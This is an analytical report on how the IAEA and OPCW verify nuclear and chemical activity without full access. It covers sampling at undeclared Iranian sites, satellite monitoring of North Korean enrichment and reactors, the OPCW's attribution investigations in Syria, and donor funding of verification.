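The IAEA used satellite images to follow shipping containers that arrived at and left the Turquz-Abad site between 2010 and 2018. Commercial images show that Iran began emptying the site in summer 2018, according to FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. In early November the IAEA saw in commercial images that someone was scraping and landscaping the ground. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* describes earth and rubble spread over the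 places where containers had stood.

Images could not show what had been in the containers. In February 2019 inspectors took environmental samples, which can reveal less than a millionth of a gram of uranium. FDD points out that a sample shows only what was at the exact spot sampled, so the older images probably helped inspectors choose where to sample.

The laboratories found particles of processed natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium, and low-enriched uranium that contained uranium-236. This isotope forms when uranium is irradiated in a reactor and is almost absent in nature, so some of the material cannot have come directly from Iran's natural uranium mines. The IAEA concluded that the containers had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both.

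The agency also used the samples to test whether Varamin and Turquzabad were connected. In February 2025 it reported indications, supported by the sample results, that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad. But the work at Varamin could not explain all the types of uranium found at Turquzabad, so some of it must have come from elsewhere. The agency believes that Iran took some containers away intact in 2018. Iran says it dismantled all of them on the spot, and has shown officials a film of how quickly this can be done. It promised information on where the dismantled containers went but had not provided it by early 2025.

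Without the Israeli disclosures, the IAEA would probably never have visited either place. Once it had the samples, it could conclude that uranium had been there without having to trust Israel. The particles do not show who brought it, exactly when, or what for. In 2021 unnamed sources told AFP that there was no sign of uranium processing at Turquzabad, only of possible storage.

### The report of May 2025

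At the Board's request, the Director General compiled the evidence in a report on 31 May 2025. It covered the two places above and two others, Lavisan-Shian and Marivan.

| Place | IAEA's assessment | Physical evidence | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Work in 2003 to make neutron sources from uranium metal | None from the site, which Iran cleared in 2003–2004 | The city needed the land for a road |
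| Marivan | Explosive tests in 2003 | Depleted uranium particles | Mining and disposal of old munitions |
| Varamin | Pilot conversion plant, 1999–2003 | Particles of processed uranium | Extraction of sodium sulphate, later sabotage |
| Turquzabad | Storage of material or equipment, 2009–2018 | Natural, depleted and low-enriched particles | Ordinary warehouses and scrap, sabotage |

The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It found no credible indications that Iran was running such a programme in 2025. Albright and colleagues object that the word "structured" obscures the weapons work that continued in a looser form after 2003. They also criticise the agency for leaving out roughly 15 other major sites described in the archive.

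One part of the case came from the agency's ordinary accounting. Between 1995 and 2000, Iran made uranium metal in secret experiments at the Jaber Ibn Hayan laboratory. It declared the experiments and the leftover waste in 2003 and 2004. When Iran dissolved the waste at another plant in 2022, the IAEA measured the uranium in it and found less than Iran had declared. The agency concluded that some material from the experiments was missing and that measurement errors could not explain the difference.

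The agency connects this gap to Lavisan-Shian, believing that the metal used there came from about ten kilograms of undeclared metal made at the laboratory. The accounting supports the claim that uranium is missing, but it cannot show that anyone took the metal to Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA needs other information to establish that, because Iran cleared the site so thoroughly that inspectors could not take useful samples in 2004.

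The conclusions about Marivan depend even more on supplied material. The IAEA says that Iran tested four full-scale explosive systems there, of the kind that would compress a weapon's core, and planned a test with nuclear material. Another government had given the agency photographs of what it took to be housings for neutron detectors. Inspectors found depleted uranium, but in 2023 Iran offered an explanation that the agency considered possible.

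### Iran's case

Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA answered the report three days later in a note that the agency circulated as INFCIRC/1297, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The note contains all of Iran's main objections.

Iran mainly complains that the IAEA's assessments rest on forged documents and photographs from Israel, which it describes as an enemy that has assassinated its scientists, sabotaged its facilities and stayed outside the NPT. It also says that the agency traced containers from Varamin to Turquzabad with a single poor-quality satellite image. Israel's hostility is a good reason to check its information carefully, and it would be fair to ask the agency to publish the image. But the source of a tip doesn't affect laboratory results from samples that inspectors took themselves.

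Iran accepts that the particles exist but says it doesn't know where they came from and that sabotage is the most likely explanation. It installed cameras at Turquzabad only after the media mentioned the site, so they could not have recorded any saboteurs. Iran promised documents on the alleged saboteurs "in due course". The idea has some plausibility because Israel had shown that its agents could operate in Tehran and had named the site months before inspectors arrived. But a saboteur would have needed several types of uranium and access to both places, and would have had to leave particles where inspectors were going to look. Sabotage also doesn't explain why Iran began to empty Turquzabad before Netanyahu's speech, or what happened to the uranium missing from the laboratory's accounts.

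Iran argues that no uranium could have gone missing because the material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. But the agency is questioning whether the waste contained as much uranium as Iran had said when the agency sealed it, and a seal can show only that nobody removed anything afterwards.

Iran has a stronger case when it complains that it has not seen the evidence. According to the note, several of the claims were new to it, including the presence of uranium hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin and a match between particles from the laboratory and from Turquzabad. The IAEA replies that it gave Iran detailed information in 2019 about the basis for its questions, and that Iran then had years to answer them. That reply covers the original questions but not the conclusions the agency reached later. If Iran's account is right, the secretariat did not keep its 2014 promise to raise concerns with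 a state first. It may not have been free to show Iran some of the material, but then it should have given less weight to the claims that relied on it, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Finally, Iran says that the Board closed all these matters in 2015. But the IAEA distinguishes issues that are "no longer outstanding" from issues that are resolved. It had stopped pursuing Lavisan-Shian and Marivan because it saw little prospect of learning more, or because Iran had offered a possible explanation, but its assessment of what happened there had not changed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also finds Iran's argument unconvincing. It says the agency was looking for undeclared nuclear material and had not reopened the old weapons file, although the two subjects were connected. Inspectors took their samples in 2019 and 2020, so the 2015 decision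 could hardly have settled what they would find.

### The Board's finding of June 2025

On 9 June Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that Iran had still not given technically credible explanations for the particles (Global Issues, *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*, 2025). On 12 June, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the Board adopted a resolution introduced by France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

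The text the IAEA published is narrower than much of the public argument about it. The Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. The Board took note of the secretariat's conclusions about a past structured programme, but it did not find that Iran was building a weapon.

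Both findings would hold even if the Board had ignored every document from Israel. Iran would still have had to explain uranium at two undeclared places and a shortage in its own accounts, and its answers had not satisfied the inspectors. Without those documents, it would be much harder to support the description of what the uranium was for. The samples from Varamin are good evidence of conversion work, but such work could also be part of a civilian programme. The claims about neutron sources and full-scale explosive tests come mainly from documents and photographs that Iran says it can't properly examine.

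## What can satellite images establish when inspectors are shut out?

At Varamin and Turquzabad the IAEA could check satellite images by taking samples on the ground. It has had no such chance in North Korea since the government expelled its inspectors in April 2009, and very little in Iran since Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites there in June 2025. In both countries it now relies mainly on commercial images and open sources.

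North Korea openly makes nuclear weapons, so the IAEA mostly wants to know which plants exist and whether they are running. In Iran, it has to account for uranium it measured before the bombing, and satellite images are much less useful for that.

### Signs that a plant is running

Analysts look for things a process must take in or give off, such as the heat from a reactor. The 5-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon began discharging cooling water in July 2021, which suggested to the IAEA that it was operating, according to Global Issues' *IAEA ‘deeply troubled’ by DPRK nuclear reactor development* (2021). The newer light water reactor beside it discharged warm water during what the agency took to be test operation, The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA "Signs of Operation Continue at North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility Reactor* reported in March 2024.

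The Radiochemical Laboratory, where North Korea extracts plutonium from spent fuel, needs steam to operate and appeared to be active for about five months in 2021. Waste treatment or maintenance would have taken less time, so the IAEA inferred that North Korea had processed a full batch of fuel. Grossi reported another reprocessing campaign from January to September 2025, according to Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper.

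The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) estimates that the 2025 campaign yielded four to six kilograms of plutonium. It also notes that the laboratory uses steam to treat waste after extraction, so smoke from the steam plant does not show exactly when extraction ended. In 1992, samples from Yongbyon revealed three separate extractions. Without samples, the agency can tell roughly when the laboratory was operating but can't measure the plutonium it produced.

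Centrifuge plants are harder to assess from satellite images because little of their activity is visible from above. Analysts look at the power supply and cooling equipment. Vehicle traffic is a weak sign that a plant is operating. In 2021 the IAEA saw regular traffic at the Yongbyon enrichment plant while the plant appeared not to be running, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

The table sets these signs beside the agency's statements in 2026.

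| Place | Signs the IAEA has cited | Statement in 2026 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-megawatt reactor, Yongbyon | Cooling water | "Likely" still operating | Amount of plutonium in the fuel |
| Radiochemical Laboratory, Yongbyon | Steam, deliveries of chemicals | Reprocessed fuel in 2025 | Amount of plutonium extracted |
| Light water reactor, Yongbyon | Warm water | Operating since the end of April | Purpose of the fuel it irradiates |
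| New enrichment building, Yongbyon | Size, power supply, cooling equipment | Second enrichment plant at the site | Number and output of centrifuges |
| Annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang | Construction in 2024, later signs of operation | Operating since January | Number and output of centrifuges |

### How the agency words its doubts

On 18 November 2026 Grossi told the Board that North Korea had been extending its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon since mid-September. By late October the extension was "externally complete", which describes only the outside of the building. *UN Nuclear Watchdog Voices “Serious Concern” As North Korea Expands Uranium Enrichment* (Birchall, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the 5-megawatt reactor "likely continues to operate in its seventh irradiation cycle", where "likely" marks an inference from outside signs.

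For years the IAEA called the original plant the "reported" enrichment facility, because its inspectors had never seen the centrifuges. The agency knew of them from Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist whom North Korea had shown around the plant in November 2010.

The agency was even more cautious about Kangson. It first mentioned the complex in September 2020, in conditional sentences, and noted only that Kangson "shares some characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant. According to Daum's *IAEA suspects Kangson facility of enriched uranium production*, Grossi said that "we were a bit more prudent" at first, but that further analysis had shown the complex to be relevant. By June 2025 he was calling it "the Kangson enrichment plant". In between, North Korea had published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, at an enrichment plant, which probably made the agency more confident.

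### A judgement that North Korea confirmed

In December 2024 North Korea started another large building at Yongbyon. Grossi told the Board on 9 June 2025 that it had "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant". CSIS (2026), a Washington research centre, quotes this statement and says the outside of the building was finished in June 2025.

The length of a hall is a useful clue because centrifuges stand in long rows, and a designer who copies a layout needs a hall of the same length. Arms Control Wonk's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* points out that the first two halls at Yongbyon are 93 metres long inside, the same as the original halls at Kahuta in Pakistan. A. Q. Khan, who ran Kahuta, had supplied North Korea with enrichment technology.

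On 3 June 2026 Kim visited a new enrichment plant, and state media published photographs of the interior. The IAEA compared them with its satellite images and identified the plant as the new building, according to *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026), an account of the agency's August report. The photographs showed cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages, on both floors, so the agency worked out that the building had room for up to 28 cascades.

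The IAEA appears to have identified the building correctly a year before North Korea showed the inside. The identification is not quite certain, because state media did not give the plant's location and the building resembles the one at Kangson. But the layout fits, and North Korea had little reason to invent a plant that outsiders already suspected.

The photographs did not settle how much uranium the plant can enrich, which depends on the number of centrifuges in each cascade, the output of each machine and how much of the time they run. In a hypothetical case where a cascade has between 150 and 350 centrifuges, one model produces twice as much as another, and the plant runs between half the time and all of it, the highest estimate is more than nine times the lowest. The example shows why the IAEA gave no figure for output.

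VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, estimated that all of North Korea's known plants together could make about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). The figure is useful for planning, but it relies on assumptions about the plants' machines that no outsider has been able to test.

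### Plants that analysts missed

Analysts succeeded at Yongbyon, a site they had watched for decades, but they have done worse with other facilities. A satellite photographed the Kangson plant under construction in 2002, but the plant did not appear in an IAEA report until 2020. Nobody outside government had publicly identified the centrifuge hall before Hecker saw it in 2010, although it was in a building that inspectors had known until they left in 2009. Analysts had no reason to look at Kangson, and they could learn too little from the outside of the centrifuge building.

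There may be more such plants. In November 2026 Grossi spoke of enrichment at Yongbyon and Kangson. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) adds a third site, Kusong. South Korea's unification minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities. The counts may differ partly because some treat buildings at Yongbyon as separate facilities.

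### Inspectors' partial returns to Iran

IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency withdrew them all by the end of June, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

The inspectors returned to Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power plant, in late August. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for the other sites. Inspectors then visited several of the 13 declared facilities that the bombing had not affected. In November the Board demanded fuller reports on the uranium. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day but let some visits continue. By 27 February 2026, the IAEA had visited all 13 facilities except an unfinished power station with no nuclear material.

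The IAEA had not visited any of the eight facilities affected by the bombing, including the known enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Inspectors could confirm that nobody was reprocessing fuel at the Tehran research reactor, but they had no access to the uranium that mattered most.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. For the next few months it relied on satellite images, which worked well for tracking damage. On 3 March the IAEA saw that strikes had damaged the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant. Iran reported an attack on its heavy water plant at Khondab on 27 March, and an image showed severe damage there two days later. The agency also saw damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

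Inspectors went back to Bushehr at the start of June. On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that provided for diluting the enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. A week later Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But on 8 July Donald Trump declared the memorandum over. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) has published a Persian text of the agency's report of 13 November, which records that inspectors were refused access even to the Tehran reactor that summer. In September and October they again saw only Bushehr.

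### The Isfahan tunnels

Before the strikes, Iran kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. On 6 February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed regular vehicle movements around the entrance, and asked to check the tunnels and the uranium. Iran refused, saying that the complex had been attacked.

The vehicles could have been taking uranium away, clearing rubble, strengthening the entrance or bringing in supplies. One reason to ask whether they were taking uranium is that Araghchi had written on the first day of the June 2025 attacks that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials", according to the IAEA. Grossi replied the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer. Iran did not declare one, but the agency has not accused it of moving the uranium.

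In June 2026 Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still where it had been before the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That impression may well be right, since an analyst watching the entrance would have a fair chance of noticing a large convoy. But it is much weaker evidence than an inventory, even if most governments share it.

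### The enrichment plant without a location

The IAEA does not know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants is. Iran told the agency about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025 and agreed to let inspectors in, but the bombing began the next day. In February 2026 Iran said the plant had been attacked. The agency cannot confirm this, and does not know whether the plant ever contained centrifuges or uranium. Some diplomats suspect it is inside the tunnel complex, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

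Earlier notice would have helped. Every other state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement must send the agency design information as soon as it decides to build. Iran stopped following this rule in February 2021 and went back to an older version, which requires it to report a plant only about six months before nuclear material arrives. If analysts had known the location and starting date, they could have searched old images for spoil heaps, ventilation shafts and power lines, although they still could not have seen an underground hall.

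In February 2026 the agency offered to begin by examining the plant's design in an office in Tehran. That would have given it the plant's location without sending anyone to a bombed site. It had still received nothing by November.

### Why an image cannot account for the uranium

In its last estimate, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched up to 60% at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025, the day the first strikes began. Its staff had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and estimated the other 8 from Iran's reports and the plants' operating records. Another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium was also in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process. Nobody outside Iran knows how much of this uranium survived or where it is.

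An inspector checks a stock of uranium by counting the cylinders, reading their numbers, weighing them and measuring the uranium's enrichment. Between visits, seals and cameras preserve what the IAEA calls "continuity of knowledge".

A satellite image cannot replace any of these steps, and the stock is small enough to move quickly. As a solid compound with fluorine, the 440.9 kilograms of uranium would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub. Safe storage takes more room because the uranium has to be divided among separate containers, but a few lorries could still carry it all. If a satellite passes once a day, the lorries have almost 24 hours to come and go between passes.

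Small losses matter too. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contain a significant quantity (25 kilograms) of uranium-235. Iran could therefore remove less than a tenth of the stock and have enough for roughly one bomb after further enrichment. An image of a tunnel entrance could not show that the rest was still inside.

The agency aims to detect such a loss within a month, but when it reported on 13 November 2026, it had been unable to check for 17 months. Inspectors who return will have to measure everything again. If they find less than 440.9 kilograms, they will need records or debris to distinguish what the bombs destroyed from what someone took away.

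### "No sign of diversion" and verified non-diversion

An analyst who sees no suspicious lorries in satellite images can report finding no sign of diversion, but the value of that report depends on how likely the analyst was to notice a diversion. The IAEA can verify non-diversion only after it has compared a state's declaration with the material itself and accounted for any difference.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran has moved 42 kilograms, and that images would reveal such a move one time in ten. If the images show nothing, the chance falls only to about 18%. If an inspection that would detect the loss nine times in ten finds nothing missing, the chance falls to about 2%. These numbers are invented, but finding nothing is stronger evidence when the method used is more likely to detect a move.

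The agency's inability to verify is equally poor evidence of guilt. In November it reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly describes this as a deficiency of control, not evidence of diversion, and Tabnak makes the same point. Both sides in the dispute have an interest in blurring the distinction.

The Board can report Iran to the United Nations without evidence of diversion. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires only a finding that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. Governments wrote the rule this way because a state that had diverted material could otherwise protect itself by keeping inspectors out. The Board made this finding in June 2025, repeated it in June 2026 and referred Iran to the Security Council that September.

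Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV. He has a point about how the monitoring gap began, since inspectors were working in Iran until the day Israel attacked. His argument is less convincing for the period since then, because Iran let inspectors into Bushehr during the war and could send a written account of its uranium without admitting anyone. But such an account would also help someone choose targets, so Iran's reluctance to provide one does not prove that material is missing.

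### After the referral

Grossi suggested to the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that returning to the Cairo agreement could help with the bombed sites. In his November report, he proposed "technical and gradual measures", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Neither side changed its position at the Board meeting that followed. On 18 November Iran, Russia and China said that inspections could fully resume only once the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports both statements.

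On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, set a different condition. He said the IAEA could not demand inspections of the bombed sites while it was unwilling to condemn the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. He added that Iran did not object to readmitting inspectors to all its facilities, as before the war. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the 2025 attacks that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, but Iran wants the agency to condemn the American and Israeli strikes by name.

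## How did the OPCW come to investigate from a distance?

During the Syrian civil war, the OPCW also had to work without access to the relevant sites. It had much less experience than the IAEA with images and open sources, because its ordinary work had rarely required them.

### Why the OPCW had needed little outside information

OPCW inspectors normally worked on site, at the stockpiles and chemical plants that member states had declared. Satellite images add little to such visits, and a plant that makes pesticides can look much like one that makes nerve agents.

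The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for investigations of alleged attacks, but its procedures assume that inspectors can reach the site, take samples and question witnesses. In 2019, a group of the OPCW's scientific advisers completed a study of investigative methods, which is included in the *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Ninth Session* (2020). According to the study, the OPCW's missions since 2013 fall outside the Convention's procedures and have involved situations "previously thought unlikely". Inspectors have had to assess videos, social media posts and samples that other people collected, often in places too dangerous to visit.

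### From the Fact-Finding Mission to the joint mechanism

OPCW inspectors were central to a UN mission that investigated chemical attacks in Syria in 2013. Syria joined the Convention that October, and the OPCW verified the removal and destruction of its declared stockpile. But reports of chlorine attacks followed. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that the Convention's schedules do not list it, although using it to harm people makes it a chemical weapon. Destroying the declared stockpile therefore could not rule out further attacks.

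In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General set up the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) to determine whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria. That May, attackers ambushed an FFM convoy on its way to the town of Kafr Zeita. The team then turned to interviewing witnesses outside the country.

The FFM had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) to do so. The JIM started from the FFM's findings and attributed six incidents, four to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State group.

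The JIM ended because Russia vetoed its renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the JIM blamed Syria for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and vetoed two more drafts in November. Russia objected that the investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun and had relied on material from opposition-controlled areas. This was a weakness in the evidence, but requiring site visits would make attribution impossible wherever a government or fighting kept investigators out.

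| Body | Period | Creator | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN mission with OPCW inspectors | 2013 | UN Secretary-General | Did anyone use chemical weapons? |
| Fact-Finding Mission | Since 2014 | OPCW Director-General | Did anyone use chemical weapons? |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015–2017 | UN Security Council | Who used them? |
| Investigation and Identification Team | Since 2019 | OPCW Conference of the States Parties | Who used them, in cases the JIM had not settled? |

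### The decision of June 2018

With the Security Council deadlocked, the United Kingdom and its allies took the question to a special session of the Conference of the States Parties, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the Conference voted by 82 to 24 to have the secretariat identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The 82 votes were 77% of those cast, above the required two thirds, but came from fewer than half of the OPCW's members.

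Supporters argued that attackers would go unpunished if nobody could name them. The decision also had a legal basis in the Convention, as the OPCW (2020) explains in the first report of the Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). Under the Convention, the Conference must oversee implementation and review compliance. Inspectors investigating alleged attacks are also to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons.

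Russia and other opponents replied that only the Security Council could assign responsibility, and that the decision amended the Convention without following the amendment procedure. They had a point about the word "origin", since knowing where a weapon came from does not always show who used it. But the Conference has broad powers over compliance, and it left the consequences of any finding to governments, so the decision's supporters seem to have had the better legal case. After the decision passed, Syria and some other members refused to recognise the IIT or assist it.

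The decision also allows any member investigating a suspected chemical attack on its own territory to ask the secretariat for help identifying those responsible. The scientific advisers warned that such help could draw OPCW staff into criminal trials, and urged the secretariat to work out the legal issues first.

### The secretariat's analytic capacity

The IIT began work in June 2019, a year after the vote. It is part of the secretariat and has no judicial powers, so it cannot compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. Its staff size and spending are unclear.

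It is also unclear whether the OPCW has a standing unit comparable to the IAEA's Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit or its open-source section. The available evidence suggests a smaller capacity that depends more on outside help. For its first investigation, the IIT requested both satellite images and analysis of them. The OPCW (2026) states in the team's fifth report that the IIT "requested and analysed" satellite images, maps and 3D models, so the team may now do more of the interpretation itself.

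In 2019 the OPCW's advisers said that the secretariat had built its own systems for managing information from these missions but would need enough money to maintain them. They wanted it to keep this capacity between investigations instead of rebuilding it for each one. They also thought the secretariat could never employ every kind of forensic expert it might need, and suggested signing agreements with outside laboratories in advance.

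### Choosing incidents

By June 2019 the FFM had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used in 39 incidents. The IIT excluded the six that the JIM had attributed and chose nine of the remaining 33 as its initial focus. In choosing them, it considered the number of casualties, the chemical involved, and how much reliable information was available, such as samples and eyewitness statements, and it looked for patterns among similar incidents.

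By January 2026 the team had published five reports on seven incidents. Six were on the original list, and the team added the seventh, an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, after the FFM reported on it in 2022.

Concentrating on serious and well-documented cases is sensible for a team with limited resources, but it makes the seven incidents an unrepresentative sample. Their results are therefore weak evidence of who was responsible for the other incidents. An attack in an isolated place with few witnesses is less likely to reach the IIT.

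### Testing rival scenarios

The Syrian government and its allies claimed that armed groups and rescue workers had staged chemical attacks to discredit it. For its first investigation, the OPCW team therefore drew up four scenarios:

- someone brought chemical weapons to the site and used them there
- an aircraft dropped them
- someone launched or spread them in another way
- there was no chemical attack, but someone added chemicals later to make a conventional attack look like one

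For each scenario, the team also asked whether the people involved had followed orders or acted on their own. It then examined military activity and the weather, the munition and its impact, possible aircraft, victims' symptoms, the origin of any remnants, and the chemical analyses.

Suppose investigators have a video of a crater and a soil sample that contains sarin. Both fit all four scenarios. If hospital records show patients with pinpoint pupils within half an hour of the explosion, someone is much less likely to have added the sarin hours later. If the fragments come from a type of bomb that only aircraft carry, and observers recorded a plane overhead at the minute of the explosion, an air attack becomes the best explanation. No single item has to be conclusive, but investigators need to check that the items do not all come from the same source.

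The IIT received names of people who had supposedly staged attacks, but found nothing that linked those people to the incidents it was investigating. It also pointed out that anyone who staged an attack with real chemical weapons would have used them within the meaning of the Convention, and would fall within the IIT's mandate.

### Authenticating images and tracing objects

A genuine video can still mislead if someone gives it the wrong date or place. Investigators usually look for the original file, because social media sites often remove the data that records when and where it was filmed. They compare buildings and hills in the video with satellite images, and check whether the shadows and weather fit the alleged time. These checks can show where and roughly when a scene was filmed but not whether it was staged, so the IIT also compares videos with witness statements and physical evidence.

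For samples and munition remnants, the team examines the chain of custody, the record of who held an object and when. The secretariat can control storage and shipment to a laboratory after it receives an object, but for the time before that, it has to assess other people's records and statements. The FFM received a gas cylinder from Kafr Zeita on 12 April 2017, more than six months after the attack there. OPCW custody after that date can't rule out earlier tampering, so investigators need other evidence, such as early photographs of the same cylinder or traces in its metal and paint.

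The advisers proposed narrowing this gap with procedures and equipment that would let people outside the OPCW collect samples and pass them on in a forensically sound way. They also suggested devices that record when and where someone takes a picture.

### Outside experts

For its fifth report, on the attack at Kafr Zeita, the IIT reviewed more than 15,600 files, totalling over 980 gigabytes, and 53 witness statements. The files average about 63 megabytes, so many were probably videos, images or 3D models. The team approached four OPCW-approved laboratories, a forensic institute and an independent chemist, and consulted two toxicologists. According to the OPCW, the experts came from different countries and institutions, and none had worked on the incident before.

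Using new experts reduces the risk that someone will defend an earlier opinion. But the investigation still depends partly on the FFM, because the IIT starts from the FFM's findings and reuses its evidence. In 2019, the advisers had recommended that anonymous outside reviewers check the technical findings of each investigation as a further safeguard.

The IIT also depends on what governments choose to provide. Sixteen states gave it information or other help for its first report. Syria cooperated for the first time during the Kafr Zeita investigation, when the authorities that took over after Assad's fall gave the team full access to the country and original documents.

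### Reasonable grounds

The IIT names those responsible only if it has "reasonable grounds" to do so. The OPCW defines this as enough reliable information, consistent with other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that someone was involved. UN commissions of inquiry use the same standard, as does the International Criminal Court when it issues an arrest warrant. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof.

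Investigators could, in principle, have reasonable grounds to suspect two rival parties at once, but the IIT went further in its first report. It blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks and described this as the only conclusion it could reasonably reach from the information as a whole. It was more cautious about individual commanders. It thought such attacks could happen only on orders from the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces, but it could not establish the chain of command for these three attacks.

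The team also decided not to count Syria's refusal to cooperate, or threats against witnesses, as evidence of guilt. The IIT's caution is appropriate because a government may refuse to cooperate for reasons unrelated to a particular attack. The IAEA's Board, by contrast, can find a state in non-compliance because inspectors cannot verify its material.

### Findings of fact and findings of non-compliance

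The IIT can conclude that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder, but not that Syria violated the Convention. The member states make that judgement, as they do at the IAEA, and only courts can convict individuals. The IIT's reports go to the Council and the UN Secretary-General, and it shares its material with a UN body that prepares case files for prosecutors.

A factual finding may leave the governments little to decide about the law. The Convention bans the use of chemical weapons in all circumstances, so a state whose air force has used them has violated it. The division between finding facts and judging them matters more for the consequences. The Conference can suspend a member's rights on evidence that would justify an arrest but not necessarily a conviction, and the accused state has no trial in which to contest that evidence.

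### What the scientific advisers recommended

The advisers made 36 recommendations in 2019. They urged the secretariat to consider using commercial satellite images and drones to study a site before anyone goes there, and to strengthen its ties with specialists who can find and authenticate open-source material. They also proposed a programme of technical support from member states, modelled on the IAEA's. When the group's chair, Veronica Borrett, had to name a priority, she mentioned a forensic adviser.

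It is hard to tell how many of these recommendations the secretariat has adopted. The Kafr Zeita investigation did some of what they advise, using satellite images, 3D models and an outside forensic institute. But the IIT had also used satellite images and outside experts in its first investigation, so the recommendations may not have been the reason.

A second group of advisers studied artificial intelligence during 2025, after the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on the subject in October 2024 (OPCW, 2025). The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the group's 16 recommendations. It suggests that AI could analyse satellite images and other open sources to help inspectors prepare for missions and stay safe. This is a more modest use than deciding who carried out an attack. It also recommends hiring data scientists and software engineers. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial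 Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026) write that this hiring is partly meant to reduce dependence on outsiders, and stress that human control must remain central.

Much of this was still at the planning stage in March 2026. The advisers asked the secretariat to review where AI could help with remote sensing and open-source searches, which suggests that the secretariat had not yet settled on specific uses. They also proposed that it convert old and new declarations into a form that computers can read and search. The IAEA was already using AI to sort open-source information by 2025, so the OPCW appears to be at an earlier stage.

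## Who supplies the imagery, experts and money, and what if they stop?

Both agencies depend on governments for money and expertise, and on a small number of satellite operators for images. Some of these suppliers are parties to the disputes that the agencies investigate.

### What the regular budget leaves to donors

Every IAEA member pays an assessed share of the regular budget. For 2026, that budget provides €172.4 million for nuclear verification, including €1.0 million for capital investment. The IAEA lists another €51.3 million of planned verification work as "unfunded", meaning it hopes donors will pay for it.

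| Nuclear verification | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget | €172.4 million | €172.4 million |
| Sought from donors | €51.3 million | €41.7 million |
| Total | €223.7 million | €214.2 million |
| Share sought from donors | 23% | 19% |

These shares are based on what the agency would like to spend, which may be more than it receives. Verification depends less on donors than some of the IAEA's other work does. For nuclear security, which helps states protect nuclear material from theft and sabotage, the agency seeks 85% of the money from donors.

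The amount sought for verification grew from €45.7 million for 2018–2019 to €69.1 million for 2022–2023, according to the IAEA. The figures for 2026 and 2027 add up to €93.0 million, though they include capital projects that the earlier totals may have left out.

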